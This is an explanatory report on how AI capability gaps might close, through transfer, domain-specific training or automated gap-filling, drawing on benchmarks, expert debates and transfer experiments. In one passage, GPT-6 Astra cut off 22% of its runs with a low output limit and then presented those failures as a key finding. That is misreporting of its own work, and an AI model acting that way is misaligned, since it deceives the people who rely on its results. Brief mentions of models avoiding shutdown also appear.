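# Will AI's capability gaps close through transfer or through domain-specific training, and how fast?

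## What capability gaps are and how they can close

A capability gap is a kind of task on which an artificial intelligence (AI) system falls short of a stated standard, usually the work of a competent human professional. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn patterns from vast amounts of text and then produce text, computer code or commands to other software. Their abilities are uneven in a way that human abilities are not, which researchers call jaggedness. The weak areas might improve because skill carries over from the strong ones, because developers train for each weak area separately, or because AI systems take over that training work. Which of these happens, and how quickly, affects most forecasts of what AI will do to jobs and to its own development.

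### The uneven abilities of late 2026

AI is strong in mathematics and computer security. OpenAI announced in 2026 that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Three years earlier, as The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) points out, the company was calling its models good at grade-school mathematics. In security, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, where an earlier model had scored 78.5%. Even in this field Astra has room to improve, since it scored only 42.4% on a related test, ExploitGym.

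AI models are weaker at office research work. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, gave leading models the jobs its own staff do, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and marked the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the successors of both models along with four other models and found that none met the standard for an employee.

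AI is also weak at freelance projects, but it is improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 real commissions that took human freelancers 29 hours on average. Professionals judge whether the AI's result is as good as the freelancer's. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), a Dutch news report, puts the best score at 41.3% on 10 November, up from 2.5% when the test launched in October 2025. Projects in which many files must agree with one another, such as a 3D model of a house, still fail most often. Programming jobs also fail frequently, so programming is not yet a solved field. Hong and colleagues found that models do better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones, and a client's software project may be less clearly defined than a coding problem with tests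 attached.

The phrase "jagged intelligence" comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, who posted it on social media on 25 July 2024. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traced the wording for the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Karpathy's example was a leading model that gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, although such models could already solve complex mathematical problems. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, replied that he and his co-authors had written of a "jagged technological frontier" in 2023, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have seen the phrase. The 2023 paper described a field experiment with management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI help improved their performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

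Karpathy contrasted AI with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities, as The Indian Express quotes him, "are all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes the same point in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, where she writes that a person's skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks, but that this prediction fails for AI. An employer who hires a brilliant mathematician can assume that she will manage a spreadsheet, but can't assume the same of a model that is good at mathematics. Each field where a model is weak therefore raises the question of what would close the gap.

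### How a model acquires its abilities

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text and other data. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) illustrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The paper writes each solved puzzle as a "sentence": sixteen symbols for the starting board, one symbol for each move, and a full stop. A model that learns to predict the next symbol therefore learns to predict the next move. Pretraining on ordinary text works the same way, but the internet records much more of what people write than of what they do.

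Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. One method is fine-tuning on examples, such as training the model to imitate a few hundred good replies to customer complaints. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at a task and training makes the successful ones more likely. If an automatic check decides which attempts succeeded, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For an algebra problem whose answer is 42, for example, the model writes dozens of solutions, a short program checks the last line of each, and training strengthens the patterns that led to 42 and weakens the rest. Developers can also combine the two methods, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did with its R1 model, which got the best results when it was trained to imitate thousands of long worked solutions before reinforcement learning began.

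RLVR became a major, separate stage of training with OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024. According to Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), it was so productive per dollar that developers gave it computing power they had meant for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size during 2025, but their reinforcement learning runs grew much longer.

For work that involves more than writing an answer, developers build RL environments, which are practice tasks with a setting, a set of allowed actions and a grader. For example, a model might be given a copy of an online shop's back office, told to refund a certain order, and allowed to click and type. A script then checks the database for the correct refund. The task is replayable because a thousand copies can start from the same state at once, but skills learned in a copy don't always transfer to the real system.

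Two other kinds of learning happen while a model is in use. In-context learning happens within a single session and does not change the model's weights. For example, a user shows the model four invoices with the account that the firm books each one to, and the model assigns the fifth correctly, but it cannot draw on those examples in a new session. Continual learning would retain what the model learned by updating its weights from experience on the job, so that a model in its second month at a firm no longer made the mistakes that staff corrected in its first.

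### Three routes

Suppose a model is good at mathematics and code but bad at using bookkeeping software. It posts invoices to the wrong accounts, misses duplicates and has trouble navigating the menus.

Transfer occurs when training a model on some tasks improves its performance on tasks it wasn't trained on. For example, a developer trains its next model on harder mathematics, longer programming jobs and general computer use, but not on bookkeeping, and the new model still closes the monthly accounts better than the old one. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes habits that might carry over, such as noticing a mistake and backtracking, or breaking a problem into pieces and solving each in turn. Both habits are as useful in bookkeeping as in mathematics.

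In domain-specific training, the developer trains the model directly on the tasks it does badly. To improve its bookkeeping, for example, the developer might hire accountants, build a replica of the accounting software, write several hundred practice tasks that each cover a month of books with planted errors, and add a script that compares the finished ledger with the correct one. Reinforcement learning in these environments should make the model better at using that software. Whether it also gets better at using payroll software depends on transfer.

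In automated gap-filling, AI systems do that same work. One of them reads the model's failures and finds that credit notes cause most of them, then builds the replica and the grader, generates the practice months, runs the training and tests the result. The trained model may be no different from the one the accountants helped to make. Automation saves staff time, which matters most for the thousands of small gaps that no company would assign a team to.

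In practice the two routes mix, and outsiders can seldom tell them apart. Toner's example is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes up what it finds. OpenAI said it trained the system by reinforcement learning on new browsing tasks. If that took a huge amount of training, the product is a success of domain-specific work. But a small amount may have been enough because training on mathematics and code had made the underlying model quick to learn. In that case transfer improved sample efficiency (the improvement per example), and a developer who still had to collect browsing tasks would notice only that fewer were needed. The same uncertainty applies to chart-making at Epoch, where Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. That result alone doesn't show how the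 model acquired the skill.

### Two distances, one word

People use "gap" both for the distance between a model and a human standard and for the distance between a model's best and worst fields. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, offer definitions that keep these apart. For each task *i* they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ* and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*:

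*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ

The paper then caps extreme values at a limit, for instance 3 in either direction. The average of these values gives the model's level relative to people, and their standard deviation, which the paper calls the jaggedness index *J*, gives the spread. A model that is equally far below people at everything has a *J* of zero, so a low *J* does not mean that a model is good.

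Their worked example uses two tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stood 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles, for an average of 0.49 and a *J* of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, so the average rose to 1.38 and *J* fell to 0.91. Both distances shrank, because the weak field improved faster. (Two tasks illustrate the arithmetic and prove nothing general about Gemini.)

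*J* can easily rise while a gap closes. A model one standard deviation above the human average in mathematics and one below it in bookkeeping has a *J* of 1. If the next version reaches 3 in mathematics and exactly the human average in bookkeeping, the bookkeeping gap has closed, but *J* has risen to 1.5. Any further gain in mathematics would be beyond the cut-off and leave *J* unchanged, so the index will tend to understate the spread of a model whose best fields are far past human level.

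*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compared AI systems and found that their overall levels differed but the order of their strengths and weaknesses stayed much the same, with language near the top and action planning near the bottom. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, fits this pattern less well. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, collected reports from mathematicians and engineers who found it better than any earlier model on very hard problems, and from staff at the software and media company Every, who called it a step back for writing. These are users' impressions, and opinions were divided, but they describe a model that improved in its best field and got worse in a weak one.

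The size of a gap also depends on which humans the model is compared with. A model may match the average adult at bookkeeping but fall far short of a chartered accountant. Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses the standard of most human experts on most intellectual tasks done at a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 almost meets it. His complaints are about its taste and judgment. When asked for an original paper on an unsolved problem in entrepreneurship research, the model came up with a clever research design but then produced 182 pages, because it answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

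### Toner's two questions

In 2025, Toner wrote that the outlook depends on two questions. In which fields besides mathematics and coding can developers automatically grade answers to hard problems? And how much will progress in automatically graded fields carry over to other tasks?

The grading method limits how much a model can train. If a person has to mark every attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay to have marked, and specialised work needs expert markers, who are slow and expensive. With an automatic check, computing power becomes the main limit. Toner gives this as the main reason AI advanced first in mathematics and code, where a proof checker or a set of software tests can mark millions of attempts.

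She also explains that the method suits tasks whose results can be checked easily and reliably, not, as is often assumed, every question with a definite answer. Whether a certain chemical pathway yields a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory. A poem that must satisfy a list of formal constraints has no single correct answer, yet a program can check the constraints instantly. Exact and inexact subjects therefore both contain some tasks that are verifiable and some that are not. Models do not necessarily perform verifiable tasks well. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests professional workflows with verifiable outcomes from 55 sub-industries, and the best model on its leaderboard passes 45.9% of them.

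Developers can grade more kinds of work by having one language model judge another's output. This method applies to almost anything, including legal memos, because judging is often easier than doing. Toner, for example, says she is a terrible designer but can still tell a good logo from an amateur one. However, the judge's grades can drift away from what people wanted, and whether they do has to be tested in each field.

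Her best guess fell between the extremes. Developers would find automatic grading for some further fields, which make up a small share of what people want from AI, and the resulting models would generalise well enough that hand-picked sets of hundreds or thousands of examples would suffice for many other fields. She left open how wide each set would have to be. The future would look very different if one set could cover "be a personal assistant" than if booking flights and scheduling meetings each needed their own. Her scheme also predates serious discussion of automated gap-filling. If AI systems can assemble the sets, needing ten thousand of them is much less of an obstacle.

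### What hangs on the answer

How capability gaps close affects which jobs change first and how much warning there is. If they close mainly through transfer, gaps in accounting, law and logistics should narrow at roughly the same time, whether or not anyone has targeted them. If developers must train for each field, change will come first where grading is cheap and customers are rich, and the data that companies are buying will give some warning. The economist Alex Imas points out in The Indian Express that most jobs consist of several tasks, so automating some of them may free the worker for others. A single remaining gap can therefore protect a whole occupation for a while. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, urge caution in predicting job losses from test scores, because the tasks in such tests are well defined and self-contained, and whole professions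 are not.

AI research is one of these mixed jobs. Anthropic says that its Claude models write more than 80% of the code its engineers merge, but Hong and colleagues found that models can suggest promising research directions but are poor at turning them into workable experiments. If models overcome that weakness, AI could help fix all the others faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, concluded in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration.

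In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that such momentum extends to ordinary work. He argues that test designers prefer tasks a machine can mark, so their tests leave out the complications of real projects. RLVR training also relies on tasks a machine can mark, so the best-known charts may be tracking progress where it is easiest. On his reading of OpenAI's internal data, the length of real tasks that its models complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the prominent forecasts implied.

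## Theoretical arguments about how far transfer can reach

Progress on automatically graded tasks will extend to ordinary work only if skills transfer. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes the AI companies' strategy as a bet that they will. The companies train a model on millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of different RL environments, hoping it becomes a general problem-solver that can work for weeks on an open-ended task despite errors and ambiguity. Such a model would not need a separate set of environments for each profession.

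Supporters of the bet concede that models in training need perhaps a million times as many examples as a person to learn the same thing. But a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so they think the finished model's speed of learning within a session matters more. New employees often need six months to become productive. If those six months of experience could fit into a model's context (the material it can take into account at one time), it might not need continual learning. The dispute is therefore largely about whether training on many tasks teaches a model to learn new ones.

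### Learning to learn

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that it does. He made the case in August 2026 in Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, and it has roughly this form:

1. Developers can build a huge variety of environments in which a model succeeds only if it works out its situation and learns quickly from feedback.
2. Training in all of them teaches the general skill of learning on the fly.
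3. That skill also works in settings that were not part of the training.
4. Therefore a model can become good at an unfamiliar job by doing it.

Greenblatt gives the example of an engineer at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. A model could start work there without any stored knowledge of the job and learn it through a much stronger form of in-context learning. Its training environments would need to resemble a new engineer's situation, but would not need to involve chipmaking. In an invented example, a model might run a simulated bakery with a fixed budget, faulty ovens and suppliers whose habits change in every run. Facts about one bakery would be useless in the next, so the model could score well only by learning how the current bakery worked.

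He sees early signs of this in programming. By his estimate, the best models of mid-2026 understand a large code base after an hour about as well as a person does after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2024 and early 2025, may have matched only a day of human study. These are rough impressions, and AI developers train models very heavily on programming, so the speed with which a model understands new code may reflect its knowledge of code more than a general ability to learn.

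Greenblatt's other evidence is broader but harder to interpret. He told Patel that a random sample of the environments in which Anthropic trained its model Claude Mythos 5 would probably look very different from the work people give it. If so, transfer, helped by a small amount of realistic data, must already cover much of that gap. He also finds it hard to name any mental work in which models have not improved greatly since GPT-4 came out in 2023, even work that is difficult to verify, such as writing essays. But Mythos was built with far more computing power than GPT-4, and companies had bought expert examples in many fields by then, so essay writing could have improved without transfer from training on code.

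Patel's doubts are about work that developers can't reproduce in a data centre, such as running a profitable business or negotiating a trade deal. Developers can't easily train a model for such work or find out whether training on other tasks has helped. Greenblatt replied that they could test a model in environments kept out of training and watch how it did over a few days in real settings. Success over a few days in an unfamiliar setting would be some reason to expect success over longer periods.

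That last step is open to question. In his essay on learning on the job, Patel cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks does not prepare a model for long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it. He may well be, since the length of a text and the length of a project are different things. A model could handle a very long document and still run a business badly, while a model with a short context could run one well by keeping good notes.

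Greenblatt's fallback position is that models could change the world radically even if they never became good at politics or business. They would only need to be very good at research and engineering, including AI, chips, robots and factories. If he is right, weak transfer would limit the effects of AI less, but the gaps in other fields would remain.

### Are most fields shallow?

Patel's main objection to the learning-to-learn argument is that the very able people he knows are not especially effective in fields they don't understand. He thinks a brilliant new graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran would not know what to do. A model that was good at everything in its training could be in the same position at TSMC.

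Greenblatt asked in return how much time these people had been given to learn. He believes that a person who picks up new subjects quickly would do a pretty good job after some time to train, practise and talk to experienced people. He argues that most fields are fundamentally shallow, so a smart generalist with a limited set of core skills can get going in them quickly, though he counts mathematics and physics among the deep ones. If he is right, a model with good core skills should need little extra training for most kinds of work.

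However, "shallow" can mean either that a field's ideas are easy to explain or that a newcomer can soon do the work well. Greenblatt counts AI research as shallow because its important ideas are simple. For example, he thinks people can very quickly explain scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and amount of training. But he also thinks AI researchers depend on taste and intuition about experimental details, which good researchers have and current models mostly lack. AI research is therefore slow to master even though its ideas are easy to explain, and the same may be true of negotiating, selling and managing. Patel also suggested that AI research may look shallow only because it is young and still has easy discoveries left.

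Current models' abilities also make depth a poor guide to where the gaps will be. Models are very strong in mathematics, which Greenblatt considers deep, and weaker at office work that involves no difficult ideas. An office task may instead depend on what a particular client meant last time, or on an unwritten rule that everyone in the firm knows. A generalist can learn such things quickly by asking colleagues and making a few mistakes. A model would need the same access and would have to learn from just as few mistakes.

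By this point in the interview, their views were fairly close. Patel agreed that able people do much better with experience, and said this was his point, because experience is a kind of data. Greenblatt accepted that a model would have to learn on the job at TSMC. They disagreed about how much experience it would need, and Patel said it was an empirical question how strongly training in verifiable fields transfers to other fields.

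### Patel's dilemma

Patel had attacked the companies' strategy from another side eight months earlier. The argument in Patel (2025), *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, is a dilemma:

1. Either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, or they will not.
2. If they will, it is pointless to build skills into them one at a time.
3. If they will not, human-level AI is not near.
4. Therefore anyone who expects human-level AI soon should not be enthusiastic about training on verifiable tasks.

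He points out that people do not rehearse every piece of software they might use before they start work. He sees the problem most clearly in robotics. With very little training, a person can do useful work by operating an existing robot remotely, so the hardware is good enough and the missing part is a system that learns as people do. Without one, companies have to go into a thousand homes to record how to fold laundry and pick up dishes.

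Patel draws on *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* by the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025). Millidge saw the effort that companies put into expert demonstrations and environments as a sign that their models lack the core of learning. He compared the practice with expert systems, an older kind of AI that required specialists' reasoning to be written directly as code, whereas specialists now supply worked examples. He doubted that companies could cover every human skill this way without great expense and a very long time, and this moved him slightly towards expecting human-level AI later.

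Skills built in beforehand may be worth paying for even if models will soon learn on the job, which weakens the dilemma. A company can train a skill once and give it to every copy of the model, whereas learning on the job has to happen again for each customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he answers that most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company. The training can also be useful in the meantime, for example if a bookkeeping model earns money for two years before a better learner replaces it.

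A more serious problem is that domain-specific training may itself produce the general learner, as Greenblatt argues. The two options in the dilemma would then be stages of one process. Patel describes the companies' bet in much the same way in his essay on learning on the job. He asks whether a company that raised its spending on environments from billions of dollars to a trillion would get a human-like intelligence that could learn anything within a session, and leaves the question open.

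In the December essay, Patel considered another way narrow training might lead to general learning. Companies could use it to build an automated AI researcher, and millions of copies of that researcher could then discover how to make models learn efficiently. He found this very implausible, since the researcher would lack a child's basic learning abilities and would have to solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. But inventors don't need the ability they are trying to create, just as engineers can design aircraft without being able to fly themselves. Poor sample efficiency might still make a model a bad researcher, especially on ideas missing from its training data, but that needs a separate argument.

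Patel also argues that the companies must expect their models to keep generalising poorly, because they train them to make PowerPoint slides, a skill that automating AI research doesn't require. This inference is weak, because a company with customers has a reason to sell slide-making today whatever it expects of its models in three years.

The other half of the dilemma, that human-level AI is far off if models can't learn on the job, depends on how expensive it is to train them for each task. Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said her work involved looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because people are valuable for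 not needing a separate training pipeline for each small task, and a laboratory gains nothing from a pipeline that fits the way it prepares its slides if it needs another one for the next task.

Patel's answer is convincing as long as engineers have to build the pipeline. If an AI system could ask the biologist for fifty labelled slides and produce a working classifier within a few hours, the objection about cost would lose most of its force. Patel would still have a point about tasks that change from day to day, before training for them is finished, and about tasks for which nobody can supply fifty examples.

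### Escape velocity

A commenter on a forum copy of Millidge's essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* takes the argument against the dilemma further. The commenter thinks that domain-specific training, repeated for one valuable skill after another, might automate most jobs within about a decade without a general learner being developed first, even if the models never learn as efficiently as people.

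The comment also describes what it calls a possible escape velocity effect. Models can already do some tasks that were not in their training. As models grow and train on more kinds of work, each new skill may take less training than the last, until a few examples are enough. Domain-specific training would then have produced a model that transfers what it knows to new tasks, learning them much as a person does.

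Some arithmetic shows how much depends on whether the savings continue. Suppose that the first field needs *c* practice tasks and that each later field needs a fraction *r* of what the one before it needed. The total for *n* fields is

*T* = *c*(1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

If *c* is 10,000 and *r* is 0.9, the fiftieth field needs fewer than 60 tasks, and the total never exceeds 100,000 however many fields there are. If the number of tasks needed instead stops falling at 2,000 per field, a thousand fields need more than 2 million in total. These figures are invented. Transfer reduces the training that later fields need in both cases, but it nearly eliminates the need for domain-specific training only in the first.

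Even with steady transfer, the effort needed to train a model in each new field might not fall. Developers tend to start with fields where they can grade answers easily, so the fields they leave until later will often be harder to train for. That added difficulty could cancel out the gains from transfer. The hundredth field might then take as much effort as the tenth, even though the model had become a much better learner.

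As an example of transfer, the commenter said Claude was getting better at the video game Pokémon without having trained on it. Outsiders can't be sure of that, because Anthropic does not publish a full list of its training tasks. The commenter gave the conclusion substantial weight but asked for figures that would settle the question, including how much it would cost to train models for every major job the way companies train them for mathematics and code, and whether the range of untrained tasks that models can do is still growing or has begun to level off.

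### Does it matter how the model learned?

The distinction between a general learner and a specially trained model may stop mattering if AI systems do the training work. Suppose an AI has to run a restaurant. A general learner would take over and work out what to do, as a new human owner does. A less capable system might collect records from successful restaurants, build a simulated restaurant and train a model in it. If AI systems could do all that in an afternoon for a few dollars, the owner would have a competent manager in both cases. The distinction is not sharp for people either, since they go to school and set themselves exercises. Once one model has the skill, developers can copy it to all the others.

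The argument is sound if the training is quick and cheap, but for many jobs that is disputed. Restaurants may not want to hand over their records. A simulation may leave out whatever makes customers come back, and somebody has to notice the omission. For a new kind of business, no records exist. People also sometimes do things that nobody has done before, and no collection of examples can cover them directly.

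One reply is that an AI good enough to build a restaurant simulation may already know enough to run a simple restaurant, in which case the simulation would only improve on a decent start. Another is that more capable models should need less of this special preparation. Both replies, however, depend on transfer. Automated gap-filling can substitute for a general learner where examples or realistic simulations are available, but elsewhere the model has to rely on what it has learned from other work.

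### General but weak, strong but narrow

A more pessimistic argument, found in online discussions of AI forecasting, is that pretraining gives a model moderate ability across a very wide range of subjects, while RLVR can raise ability far above that level, but only in the skills to which developers apply it. On new tasks, a model has to rely on in-context learning, which works at the level set by pretraining. More pretraining will raise that level somewhat, but developers are running short of natural text. On this view, models will therefore stay jagged, and people will have to fix the gaps by changing the training data.

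In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on AI, Ruthenis suggests that the effects of training might stay narrow because deep learning, the method behind these models, finds the shallowest abilities that fit the training data. He thinks these abilities are as close to tables of stored answers as the data allow, though not literally tables. So a model that has seen ten thousand refund requests might learn many patterns that hold for refunds but no general understanding of what customers want. Ruthenis agrees that larger models are better at nearly everything, including skills that are hard to measure, but he worries that companies cannot increase the size of models much faster than they do now.

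Greenblatt's argument conflicts with this account's claim that in-context learning stays at the level that pretraining gives it. If an environment rewards a model for learning quickly within a session, then reinforcement learning trains in-context learning itself, and the strong method would improve the general ability. This raises the earlier question of whether the ability improves everywhere or only in sessions that resemble the training environments, and the two-level account can't simply assume the second answer. Greenblatt also told Patel that current models do not strike him as narrow savants, and that they can already match people who are mediocre at AI research.

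According to Karpathy, reinforcement learning runs got longer in 2025 but models did not get bigger. If RLVR improved only the abilities it trained, other abilities should have improved little that year, except through better pretraining data. Many users would say that models improved more broadly. But nobody outside the companies knows which fields the longer runs covered, so this is only weak evidence that RLVR improves abilities it doesn't train.

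People who hold the two-level view don't assume it will always be true. Models might learn to apply RLVR to themselves, which would automate gap-filling, or developers might find a way to strengthen the general level by using reinforcement learning on the prediction of ordinary text. Neither is certain to work.

### Trained networks and learning algorithms

Even if trained models transfer badly, the methods that train them may transfer well. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, emphasises this difference. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero, a learning program from the AI company DeepMind, can master either game by training on it. Researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works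 for images, sound and robot control. The essay even includes the human brain as an example, since evolution shaped it for hunting on the savannah and people now use it for string theory.

Forethought concludes that weak transfer need not keep AI out of most jobs for long. AI systems that are very good at AI research could develop a far more sample-efficient learning algorithm without leaving the data centre, using only tasks that computers can set and mark. That algorithm would probably work on real jobs too. Models would then need only about as much experience of each job as a person does, and that experience could be just as messy.

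The examples support only part of this. AlphaZero moved between chess and Go, which both have exact rules and allow a program to play unlimited practice games. Transformers learned to handle images by training on very large collections of them. Both cases show that one method can work in many fields, but not that it will learn from little data in each, which tasks like the biologist's slides require. The brain is a better precedent because people learn new jobs from little data. It proves that such a learner is possible, but it doesn't show that AI researchers, human or artificial, are close to building one.

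Forethought suggests a way to test whether a learning technique would work in physical tasks as well as digital ones. Developers could create the technique on coding and mathematics problems, then see whether it also learned quickly in a video game, in specialised accounting software and in a confusing government IT system. Success in all three would be good evidence that it would work in physical tasks. But Forethought describes generalisation from reinforcement learning so far as fairly limited, and accepts that until such a technique is discovered, developers may have to build training data for most parts of AI research itself.

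Greenblatt's proposal falls between Forethought's two categories. A model that has learned how to learn is still a trained network, so it might fail outside its training as the chess network does. But it has learned a method of learning, which might transfer to new domains as well as AlphaZero's method did. The precedents don't show which comparison is right.

### What would count as evidence

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an exchange published by Asterisk magazine in April 2025, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan tried to find observations that could settle their disagreement about transfer. They began with Narayanan's view that the outside world limits the speed of AI development. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, believes AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, while doing real tasks. That takes time, and mistakes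 can be expensive. A mistake in a research report may do little harm, but a system that shops for its user spends real money.

Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought that companies might avoid much of this learning through practice in games, simulations and their own offices. She suggested that 10 million attempts at various video games might reduce the number of real-world examples a model needs to become a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000, although 10,000 examples of long legal work would still be expensive to collect. She thought that models lacked one or two key abilities, such as noticing their own errors and learning from little data, and that once those reached human level, models could become reliable without a huge data-collection effort for each job.

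Narayanan said he would change his mind if he saw significant generalisation from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations. The most persuasive experiment would be to develop a real-world ability wholly or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving a car, planning a wedding, or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client. He would also accept an agent that a small team had made reliable enough for shopping, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. It would be a big shift if 2025 or 2026 brought a general personal assistant that worked without special preparation and that he wanted to use for email and flights.

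Cotra's main indicator was how well training on easily collected data carries over to messier tasks, such as booking flights and, more important for the dangers she worries about, making money and avoiding being shut down. She also wanted reproducible measurements of how quickly a model learns something new. Narayanan suggested giving a model a phrasebook for a language absent from its training data and seeing how well it learned the language. Cotra knew of a similar experiment but found it unsatisfying because the model had not been tested up to real fluency, which they agreed was the result to look for.

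An assistant that booked flights reliably would be evidence against a slow external speed limit, but, as with Deep Research, it would not show that transfer was responsible. Slow progress is ambiguous too. Patel says computer use has progressed much more slowly than coding, partly because tasks on live websites are difficult to replay. A strong general learner should have overcome that difficulty, so the slowness is some evidence that transfer from coding was limited at the time, though he also mentions a shortage of good visual data in pretraining.

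Cotra pointed out that researchers can't measure transfer without knowing what a model trained on, which AI companies don't tell them. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model themselves on data they have chosen.

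## Experiments that train a model in one field and test it in others

To test for transfer, researchers need an open model, which they can download and retrain, and two fields, A and B. They test the model in both fields, train one copy on A by reinforcement learning, and test that copy in both fields again. They also train another copy on B to measure how much direct training improves the model at B.

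In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained models in mathematics, programming or logic puzzles and tested them in the other fields. They used copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. They trained one copy on 20,000 mathematics problems, another on 12,000 programming problems and a third on about 8,000 puzzles, and checked the answers automatically.

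### The transfer ratio

Dividing the two gains on B gives a transfer ratio:

*T*(A→B) = (gain on B from training on A) / (gain on B from training on B)

A ratio of 1 means training on A helped with B as much as training on B did, and a ratio of 0 means training on A didn't help. If the ratio is negative, training on A made the model worse at B, which researchers call negative transfer.

In Li and colleagues' study, the original model averaged 9.07% on two puzzle tests. Mathematics training raised this to 22.42%, a gain of 13.35 points, and puzzle training raised it to 61.98%, a gain of 52.91 points. The transfer ratio from mathematics to puzzles is therefore 13.35 / 52.91, or 0.25. For programming, the original model averaged 67.46%. Programming training added 6.49 points but mathematics training took away 3.23, so the ratio from mathematics to programming is −0.50. The same calculation for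 every pair of fields gives this table:

| Trained on | Effect on mathematics | Effect on programming | Effect on puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| Programming | −0.13 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Puzzles | 0.28 | 0.60 | 1 |

These ratios are rough. The programming ratio of 0.60 is based on a gain of only 3.89 points from direct training, and one of the two programming tests has only 164 problems. Transfer also varies within a field, which the averages don't show. Mathematics training produced about half the gain of puzzle training on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, but about an eighth on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some speakers always lie.

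### Which fields benefit from training elsewhere

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six fields: mathematics, programming, science, logic, tables and simulation, which here means predicting a short program's output, or working out its input, without running it. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 problems from one field at a time and tested them on 13 tasks.

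Models improved readily at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other fields, but improved little at logic, simulation and tasks involving tables unless trained on them directly. The pattern was much the same in both sizes of model. Within mathematics and programming, training on other fields helped with the easier tests but much less with the harder ones, AIME (an American mathematics competition) and LiveCodeBench (a programming test).

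Cheng and colleagues think pretraining explains the difference between fields. Qwen2.5's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so the model may have abilities in those fields that it doesn't use reliably. Almost any reinforcement learning may make it use them more reliably. In some earlier experiments, Qwen models even got better at mathematics when the rewards were random. Logic grids and simulation problems are probably much rarer in the pretraining data, so the model would have to learn to solve them from scratch. If this is right, a high transfer ratio may reflect the abilities the model already had in B more than anything it learned from A.

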